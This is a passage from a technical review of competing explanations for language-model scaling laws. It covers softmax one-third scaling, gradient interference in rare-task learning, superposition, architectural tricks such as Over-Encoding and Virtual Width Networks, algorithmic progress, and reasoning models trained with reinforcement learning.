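The theory also doesn't cover model size. The researchers made the networks large enough for size not to matter, so the results aren't evidence about the effects of width, depth or the overlap of features. Superposition could still explain all of the gain from model size, even if the statistics of language determine the gain from data.

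### Early and late training

The real conflict is over the data term. Its exponent in Liu and Gore's formula is 1/3, because a softmax learns peaked distributions slowly. The predicted exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are about half that.

Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) added to the evidence for the one-third law in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, which derives it independently for a one-layer classifier. As training proceeds, only examples close to the boundary between two classes still contribute to the loss, and this group shrinks slowly. Using correlated inputs, or features from a pretrained network, changed the early part of the loss curve but not the late decay.

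*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) extended the explanation for language models to attention. The original account, which put the bottleneck in the language-model head, had not fully explained the later part of Pythia's training. Attention also uses a softmax, which has to put most of its weight on a few earlier tokens. In Pythia, the scores of some attention heads kept growing late in training, at close to the predicted rate of τ^(1/3). The researchers also trained a 160-million-parameter model to match the raw scores of a finished one, which bypasses the output softmax. The language-model head's scores levelled off, but the attention scores kept growing and the end of the loss curve still had an exponent near 1/3, so the language-model head can't be the only bottleneck.

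Liu and Gore raise the possibility that each exponent is correct at a different stage of training. Early in training, a model's predictions are fairly flat and the softmax behaves almost linearly, so the statistics of the text could determine the exponent. Later the predictions become peaked, and the one-third law would apply.

No experiment has tested this directly. The nearest evidence is that the earliest Pythia checkpoints do not follow the one-third curve. In their paper on peaked distributions, Liu and colleagues wrote that this stage "probably" has different dynamics. They did not measure whether the exponent at this stage equals γ/(2β) for the training text, or whether it changes with the text.

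One reason to doubt the proposal is that Cagnetta and colleagues' networks were past the early stage of training, even on small datasets. Each had made many passes over its data, with the number chosen to give the lowest loss. Another reason is that stories as simple as those in TinyStories probably lead to peaked predictions. At least for small datasets, the experiments also count against Liu and Gore's view that training steps matter more than unique text, because the loss still depended on the amount of unique text when the text was repeated.

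The order of the two limits is also a problem. If they simply added, the loss from the limited reach would fall as 1/D^0.185, more slowly than 1/D^(1/3), so it would dominate late in training rather than early. Liu and Gore's proposal requires this limit to disappear at some point, but they don't explain what would remove it.

A missing floor, or irreducible loss, may explain the difference better. In their paper on attention, Liu and colleagues point out that the language-statistics study ignored this floor, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. Prediction and measurement can still agree, because if the loss equals H_n at the usable distance, the slope of the loss against D is the slope of H_n against n divided by 2β, and a floor flattens both slopes by the same factor. But the measured exponents are not directly comparable with 1/3, which describes only the loss above the floor. If the floor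 were 44% of the loss on TinyStories, or 58% on Wikipedia, the exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 would both become 1/3. The observed slope on TinyStories flattens as larger datasets enter the fit, which a floor would cause, but so would the limited context length.

The results on simplified versions of language are suggestive but inconclusive. As the text became more predictable, the exponent for data fell from 0.55 to 0.41, and it was 0.36 for four-layer networks on real text. The exponent thus approaches 1/3 as predictions become more peaked, as expected from the softmax account. But with the standard parameterization, the exponents on real text were 0.51 for two-layer networks and 0.55 for four-layer networks.

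### Experiments that could decide

The obvious test is to train the same networks on different kinds of text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) describes such an experiment, with separate training runs for seven programming languages, ten model sizes and six amounts of data, 420 runs in all. It reports that the languages have different convergence rates. That doesn't settle the question, because Liu and Gore allow the coefficients to differ between datasets. The results would contradict them only if the exponents differed by more than the uncertainty in the fits.

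Artificial text would make a sharper test, because researchers could vary γ and β while keeping the next token equally predictable. If the statistics of language determine the exponent for data, the exponent should follow γ/(2β) throughout training. If the softmax determines it, the exponent should be near 1/3 for every text. If Liu and Gore's reconciliation is right, the exponents should differ at first and then converge.

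The results so far don't support attributing the exponents to the data alone or the network alone. The exponents change with the data, even when the data contain no power law, and with the training setup when the text stays the same. The table compares the main accounts, using *a* for how steeply the frequencies of skills or features fall, as in 1/i^(1+*a*).

| Account | Predicted exponent | What should change it | What researchers measured | Experiment that would separate it |
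|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data surface | At least 4/d for N | The dimension d of the data | 0.35 for N; an estimated d of at least 90 guarantees only 0.044 | Change the dimension but keep token frequencies fixed |
| Skills in order of frequency | a for N, a/(1+a) for D | How unevenly text uses skills | 0.35 for N and 0.37 for D, where a = 0.35 predicts 0.26 for D | Make all skills equally common; the power law in N should disappear |
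| Weak superposition | a for width | Feature frequencies | Model heads store nearly all tokens, contrary to this account | Change feature frequencies at fixed width; the number of stored features should stay near m |
| Strong superposition | 1 for width | Only very uneven feature frequencies | About 0.9 where depth also grew; about 0.4 in small two-layer networks | Change width alone in large, well-trained models and measure the overlap |
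| Averaging across layers | 1 for depth | Layers that follow a smooth path, which raise it towards 3 | 0.97 ± 0.20 in the Chinchilla runs | Change depth alone and measure whether the layers' errors are independent |
| Softmax bottleneck | 1/3 for training time | Flat target distributions, or no softmax | 0.31 to 0.37 in Pythia | Change γ and β but keep predictions equally peaked; the exponent should stay at 1/3 |
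| Language statistics | γ/(2β) for D | How fast correlations and entropy decay with distance | 0.15 to 0.19 on TinyStories and 0.13 to 0.16 on Wikipedia, with no floor subtracted | Make the same changes to γ and β; the exponent should follow γ/(2β) |

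## 2026: why larger models learn rare tasks

Most of these accounts concern the average loss, to which any one rare task contributes almost nothing. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang et al., 2026) examines why large models learn particular tasks that small ones never do. Its explanation also involves interference, but between training updates rather than stored features. In a small model, training on common tasks undoes what the model has just learned about a rare one.

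### When a smaller model cannot catch up

Huang and colleagues first argue from the scaling law alone that more data can only partly make up for a small model's size. In the Chinchilla formula, unlimited data removes the term B/D^β but leaves A/N^α, so the loss of a model with N₁ parameters can never fall below E + A/N₁^α. A larger model gets below that limit once its values of A/N^α and B/D^β add up to less than A/N₁^α.

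Suppose the larger model has N₂ parameters and a compute-optimal amount of data. Then αA/N₂^α = βB/D^β, which makes its data term α/β times its parameter term. Its reducible loss is therefore

(1 + α/β) × A/N₂^α

and this is below A/N₁^α when

N₂/N₁ > (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

The factor is 6.8 with the constants Besiroglu and colleagues fitted (α = 0.348, β = 0.366) and about 10 with the original unrounded constants. Huang and colleagues quote Chinchilla exponents of 0.46 and 0.51, which would give about 4, but neither fit has loss exponents that large. Both numbers do appear in the Chinchilla literature, but as exponents for how the best model size or dataset size grows with compute.

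The corrected constants also show how quickly the data requirement grows before the limit:

| Larger model, trained compute-optimally | Its training data | Data a 1-billion-parameter model needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 44 billion tokens | 110 billion tokens |
| 4 billion | 85 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| 6 billion | 125 billion | 89 trillion |
| 7 billion | 144 billion | No amount is enough |

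The 89 trillion figure is rough because it depends on a gap of less than 0.02 nats between two estimated quantities. It is also an extrapolation, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained on at most about 500 billion tokens and the argument needs the formula to hold with unlimited data. The argument assumes that the parameter term does not depend on how much data a model sees. If small models do worse partly because they train slowly, as Barkeshli and colleagues suspected in their graph experiments, a better training method would shrink that term.

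Even if the limit is real, it applies only to the average loss. A small model could have a higher average loss because it is slightly worse on nearly every token, and still have learned every task. To find out whether small models miss whole tasks, Huang and colleagues needed data with known tasks.

### Tasks that compete for directions

Their toy network receives a list of 1,024 random numbers and must solve one of 32 tasks, each of which depends on its own section of the list. In the main experiments, the k-th most common task had a frequency proportional to 1/k², so the most common task made up 62% of the examples and the rarest 0.06%. A linear encoder shared by all the tasks compresses the list to N numbers, and a separate linear decoder for each task then produces the answer. The network is always given the task's identity.

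Each task needs several features, which here are directions in the input, and the first matters most. Five of them carry 90% of a task's signal. Let π_k be the frequency of task k and λ_kj the strength of its j-th feature, meaning the squared error that results on each example of the task if the encoder leaves that feature out. The average loss is then

L = sum of π_k × λ_kj over all the features left out

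The best encoder of width N therefore keeps the N features with the highest π_k × λ_kj, which Huang and colleagues call utility, and drops the others.

The same quantity determines whether a rare feature can displace a common one. Suppose one of the N directions currently holds a common feature with utility μ, and training tilts it by an angle θ towards a rare feature with utility π_r λ_r. The loss changes by

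(μ − π_r λ_r) × sin²θ

so the tilt lowers the loss only if the rare feature has the higher utility. A narrow network could represent the rare task perfectly well, but only by giving up something more useful. In the solvable version of the quantization model, researchers had to assume that small networks end up with the most common skills. Here that follows from minimizing the loss, with the refinement that frequency is not enough. When Huang and colleagues made some tasks more complex than others, spreading their signal over more features, networks sometimes learned parts of a rare task before the weaker features of a common one.

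In a simplified version with one feature per task, the theory predicts that a network needs a width of k to learn the k-th most common task. Huang and colleagues trained networks of 17 widths, from 1 to 64, and the narrowest network to learn each task had the predicted width, apart from small deviations due to the gaps between the widths they tried. Longer training did not help networks learn the tasks they had missed. Six networks trained for a million steps instead of 100,000 still did about as badly on those tasks as a model that always gives the average answer.

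### Learning a rare task and losing it again

The utility rule describes the result of training. Huang and colleagues also asked what happens to a rare task during training, and why extra width changes this.

A training update is larger when there is more error left to correct. In the toy model, the combined update for the common tasks can't be larger than

2 × √(λ₁ × δ)

where δ is the common-task signal that the network has not yet captured, weighted by frequency, and λ₁ is the utility of the most useful common feature. If δ falls to a hundredth of its value, the largest possible update falls to a tenth. A wide network can capture nearly all of the common signal, and the updates for common tasks then almost disappear. A narrow one always has some of that signal left over. It may settle where the common-task updates cancel out, but when a rare example tilts one of its directions, the next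 common examples tilt it back.

A case with two tasks and one direction shows the effect. The common task needs direction a and the rare task needs direction b, at right angles to it. The network's single direction makes an angle θ with a, so its loss is sin²θ on the common task and cos²θ on the rare one, and it captures a share sin²θ of the rare task's signal. A small training step of size η has these effects:

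- a common example changes θ to θ − η × sin 2θ
- a rare example changes θ to θ + η × sin 2θ

Suppose η is 0.05 and nine common examples follow every rare one. If the network starts with 3.9% of the rare signal, one rare example raises that share to 4.7%, and the nine common ones reduce it to 0.7%. Another round of ten steps, starting from 0.7%, leaves about 0.1%. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop.

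A network with two directions sees the same examples in the same order. Its first direction settles on a, which brings the loss on the common task to zero, so common examples no longer change anything. If the second direction also starts with 3.9% of the rare signal, the first rare example again raises the share to 4.7%, but the share now stays there until the next rare example. It reaches 22% after 10 rare examples, 67% after 20 and 94% after 30.

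A small angle θ shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2ηG) over G common steps, so the length of the gap between rare examples should matter. Huang and colleagues tested this with the rarest of their 32 tasks while keeping its overall frequency fixed. They withheld the task for G steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch of 512. That batch contained about 20 rare examples at G = 64 and about 400 at G = 1,280. At every width, longer gaps left less of the rare signal at the end of training, but the decline was far steeper in narrow networks.

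Huang and colleagues' record of the training runs is better evidence that networks forgot the rare task than their final results. In narrow networks, the rare signal rose after each batch with 400 rare examples and then fell almost to zero before the next one, while wide networks kept enough of it to build on. The final results alone don't prove forgetting, because the optimizer limited how far one batch could move the weights. One batch with 400 rare examples would therefore probably teach a network less than 20 batches with 20 each, even if the network forgot nothing.

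### Two artificial tasks in real pretraining

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in language models. They trained five models with the OLMo architecture on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public collection of text, and added a small number of examples of an artificial task. The models' names are nominal.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 8 | 64 |
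| 20M | 28.8 million | 16 | 192 |
| 300M | 371 million | 16 | 1,024 |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 16 | 2,048 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 16 | 4,096 |

The models from 20M upwards all have the same number of layers, so the comparison avoids the problem with the public model families used to test superposition, in which width and depth grew together.

Both artificial tasks used 100 tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary, each with a hidden number from 0 to 99. An example consisted of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer was one of two other tokens, "pony" if the first number was smaller and "provisional" otherwise. In the addition task, the answer was the token for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half for training and half for testing, so a model could do well on the test only if it had learned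 the hidden numbers or something equivalent.

The frequencies ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a model would see about 5,000 examples in a run of 50,000 batches, roughly one for each training pair.

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models could, and they correctly answered pairs they had not seen. On addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies showed grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later learns the rule. Within a run, models learned the more frequent tasks first. The same was true when Huang and colleagues included two tasks that occur naturally in the text, completing sums and completing phrases such as "it has increased from 20 to".

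They repeated the test with the same number of comparison examples but longer gaps between them, adding 1 to every batch, 10 to every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 to every hundredth batch. Short gaps made almost no difference, but the loss on the task was higher with long gaps.

The results also show a limit to how well general loss predicts a particular ability. Du and colleagues had found that models with equal pretraining loss scored about equally on tests. When each batch contained 10 to 100 examples of a comparison task, Huang and colleagues likewise found that models of all sizes with the same loss on ordinary web text had about the same loss on the task. But with one example per batch, larger models did better on the task than smaller models with the same general loss. The smaller models followed the same curve as the larger ones at first, then levelled off one after another, each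 at a different loss.

A rule that holds for common tasks can therefore fail for rare ones without noticeably affecting the average loss. A model that guesses evenly among the 100 possible answers in the addition task has a loss of 4.6 nats on each answer. If one such answer appears in each batch of 4.2 million tokens, learning the task perfectly would lower the average loss by about 0.000001 nats. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers it by 0.20 nats, according to the corrected Chinchilla constants. Learning about 180,000 such tasks would account for that difference. Text may contain that many rare patterns, but the experiments don't show that it does, so they are better evidence about why task scores rise than about why the loss falls.

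### What the larger models had learned

Huang and colleagues designed the tasks, so they knew which features to look for. The comparison task depends on the order of the 100 tokens. In the first layer of a model that had learned this task, they found a single direction along which the tokens lay in that order. They then replaced the part of a token's vector along this direction with the corresponding part from another token. In 96% of cases, the model's answer changed to the correct one for the other token, so the model was using this direction.

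For addition, Huang and colleagues looked for Fourier modes, which are patterns that repeat at regular intervals as the sum increases, like the hours on a clock. Earlier research had found that small networks use such patterns to add. They counted a mode as present in a layer if it explained more than twice the variance it would explain if all modes contributed equally.

Both kinds of feature appeared sooner in larger models and in models that saw the task more often. Their presence correlated closely with high test accuracy. A small model that failed the test usually lacked the features, which suggests that it had not learned the task, rather than that it had learned the task but failed to express it.

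To look for gradient interference, Huang and colleagues added 100 comparison examples to every hundredth batch and examined the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients for the task. They calculated the gradient over all 10,000 examples, which shows how to move the weights to improve on the task. Then they measured its cosine similarity with the gradients of ordinary batches. The similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

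In batches that contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300M model. In the 20M model, it varied widely between batches, whether or not they contained the task. The part of the gradient from all the other text had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model. Huang and colleagues concluded that ordinary text barely interferes with the task in the larger model but overwhelms the task's signal in the smaller one.

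These measurements fit the theory but don't establish it. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a gradient, so it can't show whether common-task updates become weaker, as the theory claims. The average of 0.10 is also positive, so an update with that similarity should help the task slightly. The wide swings in similarity matter more, because they include updates that would harm the task.

Geometry may explain much of the difference in those swings. Two random vectors in n dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√n, and each neuron in the 1B model has about 11 times as many input weights as one in the 20M model. If the measurements used the same number of neurons from each model, chance alone would make the swings about 3.3 times as large in the smaller model. The measured ratio is about 4.5. A wider model might therefore have less gradient interference partly because random updates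 are less likely to line up in a larger space, even if it had not learned the common tasks any better.

Huang and colleagues describe their account as incomplete. Size may also help because larger models can represent more complicated functions and learn from fewer examples. They did not test larger language models, models trained for much longer, or extremely rare tasks. The gradient evidence comes from one task and one layer.

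### Interference between features and interference between updates

The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes the study as having a different starting point from MIT's superposition theory. In both accounts, a wider model has less interference, but "interference" means something different in each.

Representational interference is an error in reading a feature, caused by that feature's overlap with others. It occurs whenever a model processes text, during or after training, and disappears when the other features are inactive.

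Gradient interference is a change in the weights. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on a common task and g_r the gradient on a rare one. A small step of size η that improves the common task changes the loss on the rare task by about

−η (g_c · g_r)

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on the rare task rises. This happens only during training, but the loss stays higher until later examples reduce it.

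Rare features are the easiest to store in superposition, but gradient interference makes them the hardest to learn. Features interfere in a vector only when they are active together, so rare features can share dimensions with little interference. Gradient interference can occur even between tasks that never appear in the same text. The rarer a task is, the more time there is between its examples for other updates to undo what the model has learned.

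A network can have both problems, and one may contribute to the other. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) argues that superposition makes features compete for limited capacity and links this competition to forgetting. The connection is not simply that more overlap means more forgetting. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, trained a toy network on a sequence of tasks while replaying some earlier examples. Because they had built the data from known features, they could activate one feature at a time and record the vector w_i that represented it. They measured its strength and its overlap with the others as

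strength = |w_i|

overlap = Σ (w_j · w_i)²/|w_i|², summed over all j other than i

Features with low strength and high overlap faded fastest. Strong features mostly survived even when they overlapped with many others. Rarer features overlapped more, but the networks did not necessarily forget them. These relations come from curves fitted to the training records, so they don't show that overlap caused the fading. They do suggest that a feature is most likely to fade soon after it first appears in training, before its vector has grown.

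### Which picture the OLMo results support

The toy model of Huang and colleagues can't be used to tell whether rare tasks are stored with overlap, because its design rules out overlap. Its encoder keeps the N best directions and drops the rest, as in weak superposition. Elhage and colleagues had found that networks without a ReLU do this no matter how rare the features are, and this model's encoder and decoder are both linear. All 1,024 input numbers also vary on every example, even though only one task's answer counts, so the model lacks the inactive features that make sharing directions worthwhile.

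Language models have no such restriction, but their behaviour on the two artificial tasks still looks more like all-or-nothing storage than like noisy reading. The narrow models lacked the features at frequencies where the wide ones had them. Noisy reading is also less likely because each example came at the very start of a passage, where the model had only two tokens before the answer and probably few other features were active. If a narrow model had stored the order of the tokens with some overlap, it should have been able to read it fairly well there.

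This doesn't contradict the evidence for strong superposition in the language-model head, where even rare tokens have vectors of appreciable length. A model may store tens of thousands of tokens with overlap and still fail to learn a rule that connects 100 of them. The narrowest models may also have been below the critical width that Guo and colleagues found, below which a network drops some features even though it stores more features than it has dimensions. The OLMo results also don't show that gradient interference caused the failure. A small model might lack the features because they aren't useful enough to be stored, because other updates keep erasing them, or because it needs more examples to learn the rule.

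Huang and colleagues already have the direction for the comparison task, so researchers could start by tracking its strength and its overlap with other known directions in every OLMo model throughout training. If the feature in narrow models is strong but overlaps heavily with others, representational interference is the more likely cause of their errors. If the feature keeps growing and fading, the training updates are the more likely cause.

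A more decisive test would be to intervene in the training of a narrow model. Existing methods can remove the part of one task's gradient that conflicts with another's. Using one would stop ordinary text from undoing what the model learns about the comparison task, without changing the model's width. If the model then learned the task about as well as a wide one, with little increase in its general loss, the main obstacle would be gradient interference. If it learned the task only by getting worse at common ones, the obstacle would be a lack of capacity. If it acquired a strong feature but still made errors that grew with the number of other active features, the remaining problem would be overlap.

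## 2024 to 2026: gains that came without a larger model

Many recent improvements in loss or task scores came without a larger model, from changes to the input vectors, the training method, the training text, or the time a model spends on an answer. Model size can therefore explain only part of the overall progress. Some of these changes also test the superposition account, because they alter the number of vectors or dimensions but leave the layers almost unchanged.

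### More input vectors in the same width

ByteDance researchers introduced Over-Encoding in *Over-Tokenized Transformer*. The method adds input vectors for pairs and triples of consecutive tokens to the usual vectors for single tokens. For the token "York" in "New York", the model receives the vector for "York", one for the pair "New York", and one for the triple ending in "New York".

The OLMo 2 models in the main experiments have a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, which makes about 10 billion possible pairs. A table with a row for each would be far too large, so the method makes pairs share rows. It first gives each pair a number,

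index = x_i + V × x_(i−1)

where V is the vocabulary size, x_i is the number of the current token and x_(i−1) is the number of the previous one. It then divides the index by R, the number of rows in a smaller table, and uses the remainder to pick a row. With 12.8 million rows, about 800 possible pairs share each one, though most of those pairs never occur in text. The model looks up only a few rows per token, so a table of 10 million rows slowed training by less than 5%.

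The table still takes up memory. In one experiment it added 13.1 billion parameters to a model that had 1.3 billion. Over-Encoding therefore keeps the width, depth and computation per token nearly constant but increases the total number of parameters.

The gains were large for so little computation. A 400-million-parameter model with the big table matched the training loss of an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the table lowered the loss by 0.12 nats after 400 billion tokens and by 0.14 after a trillion. That model reached the ordinary model's loss 5.7 times sooner, and it reached the same scores on five tests 2.6 to 3.9 times sooner. The researchers also tried mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token:

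| Model | Loss without the table | Loss with it | Average task score without it | Average task score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1.3B | 2.554 | 2.472 | 51.0% | 52.4% |
| OLMoE-7B | 2.305 | 2.229 | 60.1% | 60.8% |

Adding millions of input vectors to the same space lowered the loss, which would be unexpected if overlap between the vectors caused much of it. In 1,000 dimensions, going from 50,280 vectors to 12.8 million raises the lowest possible mean squared overlap by about 2%. The benefit therefore came from the information in the new vectors, not from extra room between them. Strong superposition does explain why the crowding did so little harm. Only active features interfere, and each position uses only one pair and one triple.

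The benefit also grew in an unusual way. With vectors for single tokens and pairs only, and tables of 20,000 to 12.8 million rows, the training loss of the smaller mixture-of-experts model followed

L = 2.6754 − 0.0256 × log₁₀ R

Each tenfold increase in the number of rows lowered the loss by 0.026 nats. The theories that rank skills by frequency can explain this. If the i-th most common pair has a frequency proportional to 1/i, the R most common pairs make up a share of the text proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/R, which grows like the logarithm of R. Each tenfold increase in R then adds about the same share. This is only a plausible mechanism, because the table assigns pairs to rows by arithmetic, not by frequency. However, a common pair probably dominates the training of its row.

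One experiment does show that confusion between inputs hurts the model's predictions. If R is an exact multiple of V, all the pairs that share a row end in the same token, so the token's own vector can't help the model tell them apart. With other values of R, most pairs that share a row end in different tokens. The researchers compared two tables of almost equal size, each with about 3.2 million rows. The ordinary table lowered the loss by 0.036 nats, while the table whose R was a multiple of V lowered it by only 0.013. Sharing a vector is an extreme form of overlap, and it evidently does less harm when another vector helps the model tell the pairs apart.

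Enlarging the output vocabulary, unlike the input vocabulary, can hurt a small model. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* compared two 12-layer networks, 128 and 768 dimensions wide, trained on an artificial language with three characters. Reading the characters in threes helped both networks, but predicting them in threes helped the wide network and hurt the narrow one. Three characters form only 27 combinations, and 27 output vectors fit at right angles in 128 dimensions, so crowding in the language-model head can't be what hurt the narrow network. The paper suggests that the finer prediction task was too demanding for a small model that was still underfitting.

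### Wider vectors around the same layers

*Virtual Width Networks* (2025), also from ByteDance, tests the superposition account more directly. In this design, the vector passed between layers is wider than the vectors the layers compute with. Small matrices compress it before each layer and expand the layer's output afterwards. Making the layers themselves eight times as wide would take about 64 times as much computation, but widening only the vector between them adds very little.

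If features interfere in the vector that passes between layers, making that vector eight times as wide should cut the width term of the loss by seven-eighths. Researchers tried this on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.3 billion parameters per token. The widened model reached a given next-token loss with less than half as much training as the unwidened model, and the advantage grew as training went on. On the harder task of predicting the next two tokens, it trained three times as fast.

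A rough calculation with Liu and Gore's formula suggests that the wider network behaves as if it were about 1.6 times as wide as the original, whereas the theory predicts eight times. At the compute-optimal point, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1, which gives a total of 6. Halving the data multiplies the data term by 2^(1/3), from 3 to 3.78. If the wider network reaches the same total with half the data, its width term must be 6 − 3.78 − 1, or 1.22. This is 39% lower than the original 2, while the theory predicts a fall of 88%. The calculation takes the speed-up as exactly two and assumes compute-optimal proportions, which a model of this kind may not have.

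The shape of the gain doesn't match a 1/m law either. *Virtual Width Networks* reports that the loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the virtual width, so each doubling helped about equally. Under a 1/m law, the first of three doublings should provide 57% of the total gain, the second 29% and the third 14%. But three doublings are a short range, and the layers still read a compressed version of the vector, so features may interfere there however much room they have between layers. The result supports the general idea that room for representations matters separately from layer size, but it doesn't support the exponent of 1.

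### Unit-length vectors and narrow output layers

A developer can change how a network uses its existing dimensions instead of adding more. In *nGPT*, Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia kept the hidden vectors and the vectors that make up the weight matrices at length 1. Like negative weight decay in the toy model, this should help a network keep its rare features, so the superposition account predicts that nGPT will have a lower loss than an ordinary transformer of the same width.

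Loshchilov and colleagues found that nGPT reached the same loss in about 4 times fewer training steps with contexts of 1,000 tokens, 10 times fewer with 4,000 and 20 times fewer with 8,000, although each step took longer. The overlap calculation doesn't depend on context length, so keeping rare features can't be the whole explanation. Easier optimization is at least as likely. nGPT fixes the lengths of its vectors, so each update changes only their directions, and it trained well without weight decay or a warm-up phase. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count the rare tokens or features that each network retains.

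The output layer provides better evidence that width itself can be a limit. The scores that the language-model head assigns form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. Each score is the dot product of a hidden vector and a token vector, both of length m, the model's width, so the table's rank is at most m. Turning the scores into log-probabilities subtracts a constant from each row, which raises the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities of language form a table of much higher rank, a narrow model can't reproduce them exactly, however good its layers are. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

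*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) linked the bottleneck to the way small models' performance sometimes gets worse late in training and then stays flat. Models with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions tended to develop degenerate hidden vectors at that stage. This dependence on width fits the superposition account, but the damage appeared below a threshold, whereas the 1/m law is smooth. The paper's explanation also concerns which predictions the head can express, not how much noise it adds to them.

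The threshold also affects the evidence for the 1/m law. Liu and Gore left the two smallest Pythia models, which are 512 and 768 dimensions wide, out of their fit for width and depth. The smallest model they kept is 1,024 dimensions wide. Leaving the two out is sensible if narrow heads fail in a special way, but then much of the gain from enlarging a very small model comes from avoiding that failure, and the 1/m law does not describe that gain.

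### Better training methods and better text

Most improvements at constant size are unrelated to the number of vectors. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from over 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 that better training methods halved the compute needed to reach a given performance about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The paper still attributes more of the total improvement in that period to growth in compute than to better methods.

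Compute savings are proportionally larger than the reductions in loss behind them. If the reducible loss falls as 1/C^(1/6), as Liu and Gore propose, a method that lowers it by 10% saves 47% of the compute, because reaching the same loss without the method would take (1/0.9)^6, or about 1.9, times as much. A 22,000-fold saving, one estimate for the whole period, corresponds to dividing the reducible loss by only about 5.3.

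Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that 22,000-fold figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and found that the innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10. Other innovations, assessed from the literature, explained less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest depended on scale. Switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers saved little compute in small models and a great deal in large ones, because the two architectures' scaling laws had different exponents.

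A difference in exponents has this effect because the better method's advantage keeps growing with compute. Suppose the reducible loss falls as 1/C^0.15 with an old method and as 1/C^0.18 with a new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.18/0.15), or C^1.2. The saving, measured as the ratio of the old method's compute to the new one's, therefore grows by a factor of 10^0.2, about 1.6, with every tenfold increase in C. If only the coefficient differed, the saving would be the same at every scale.

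Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the other innovations made little difference to the exponents. This is good evidence for a modest form of Liu and Gore's hypothesis, in which transformers share their exponents and better recipes change the coefficients. The results also show that exponents differ between some networks that predict text. Whether future methods will depend on scale is an open question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some algorithms may emerge only at new scales, in which case progress would slow if training compute stopped growing.

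Small models have also improved considerably. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. By mid-2025 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Some of the speedup came from faster code rather than better learning. In its summary of an analysis of the contest, 4o4-ai lists a new optimizer called Muon as an early breakthrough and a change to the attention heads as a much later one. 4o4-ai also cautions that training at this size may differ substantially from training the largest models.

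Better text can raise scores at constant size too. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) filtered web pages with a classifier and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points more than the previous best model trained on open data, which was about the same size and took more compute to train. But the classifier selected text that resembles instructions and explanations, so part of the gain may come from practice with the test's format, the effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured.

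Regularization and ensembling can lower the loss even when the amount of training text is fixed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models repeatedly on 200 million tokens and found that the best weight decay was 30 times the usual value. With that setting, larger models kept improving and did not overfit. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models lowered the loss further. The ordinary recipe would need about 5.2 times as much data to match the loss their best combination reached in the limit of unlimited compute.

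These results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the superposition account. Strong weight decay raises the loss in the toy model but lowered it in Kim and colleagues' experiments, presumably because overfitting to a small dataset was a bigger problem than losing rare features.

Superposition can probably explain only part of the gain from ensembling. If interference adds independent errors of variance σ² to the scores of each of K models, averaging the scores reduces the variance to σ²/K, the same as making one model K times as wide. The ensemble needs K times the parameters of the original model, while the wider model needs about K² times. But Kim and colleagues estimated that an ensemble's loss would eventually fall below that of a single model of unlimited size. Such a model has no overlap left to remove, so the ensemble's additional advantage must come from something else,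 such as averaging out what each model learned by accident from the limited data.

They then trained a single model, 8 times smaller than the ensemble, to imitate it, and this model kept 83% of the benefit. The small model therefore had enough capacity for most of what the ensemble had learned, but ordinary training had failed to put it there. Some of the advantage of larger models may likewise come from easier learning rather than greater capacity, as Barkeshli and colleagues suspected in their experiments with graphs.

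### Reasoning at a constant size

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers produce them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without changing the architecture or the number of parameters. It tested the resulting model, R1-Zero, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

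During training, the average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model's answers grew longer. DeepSeek then had the finished model answer each problem many times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. This second gain came entirely from extra computation while answering, since the weights did not change.

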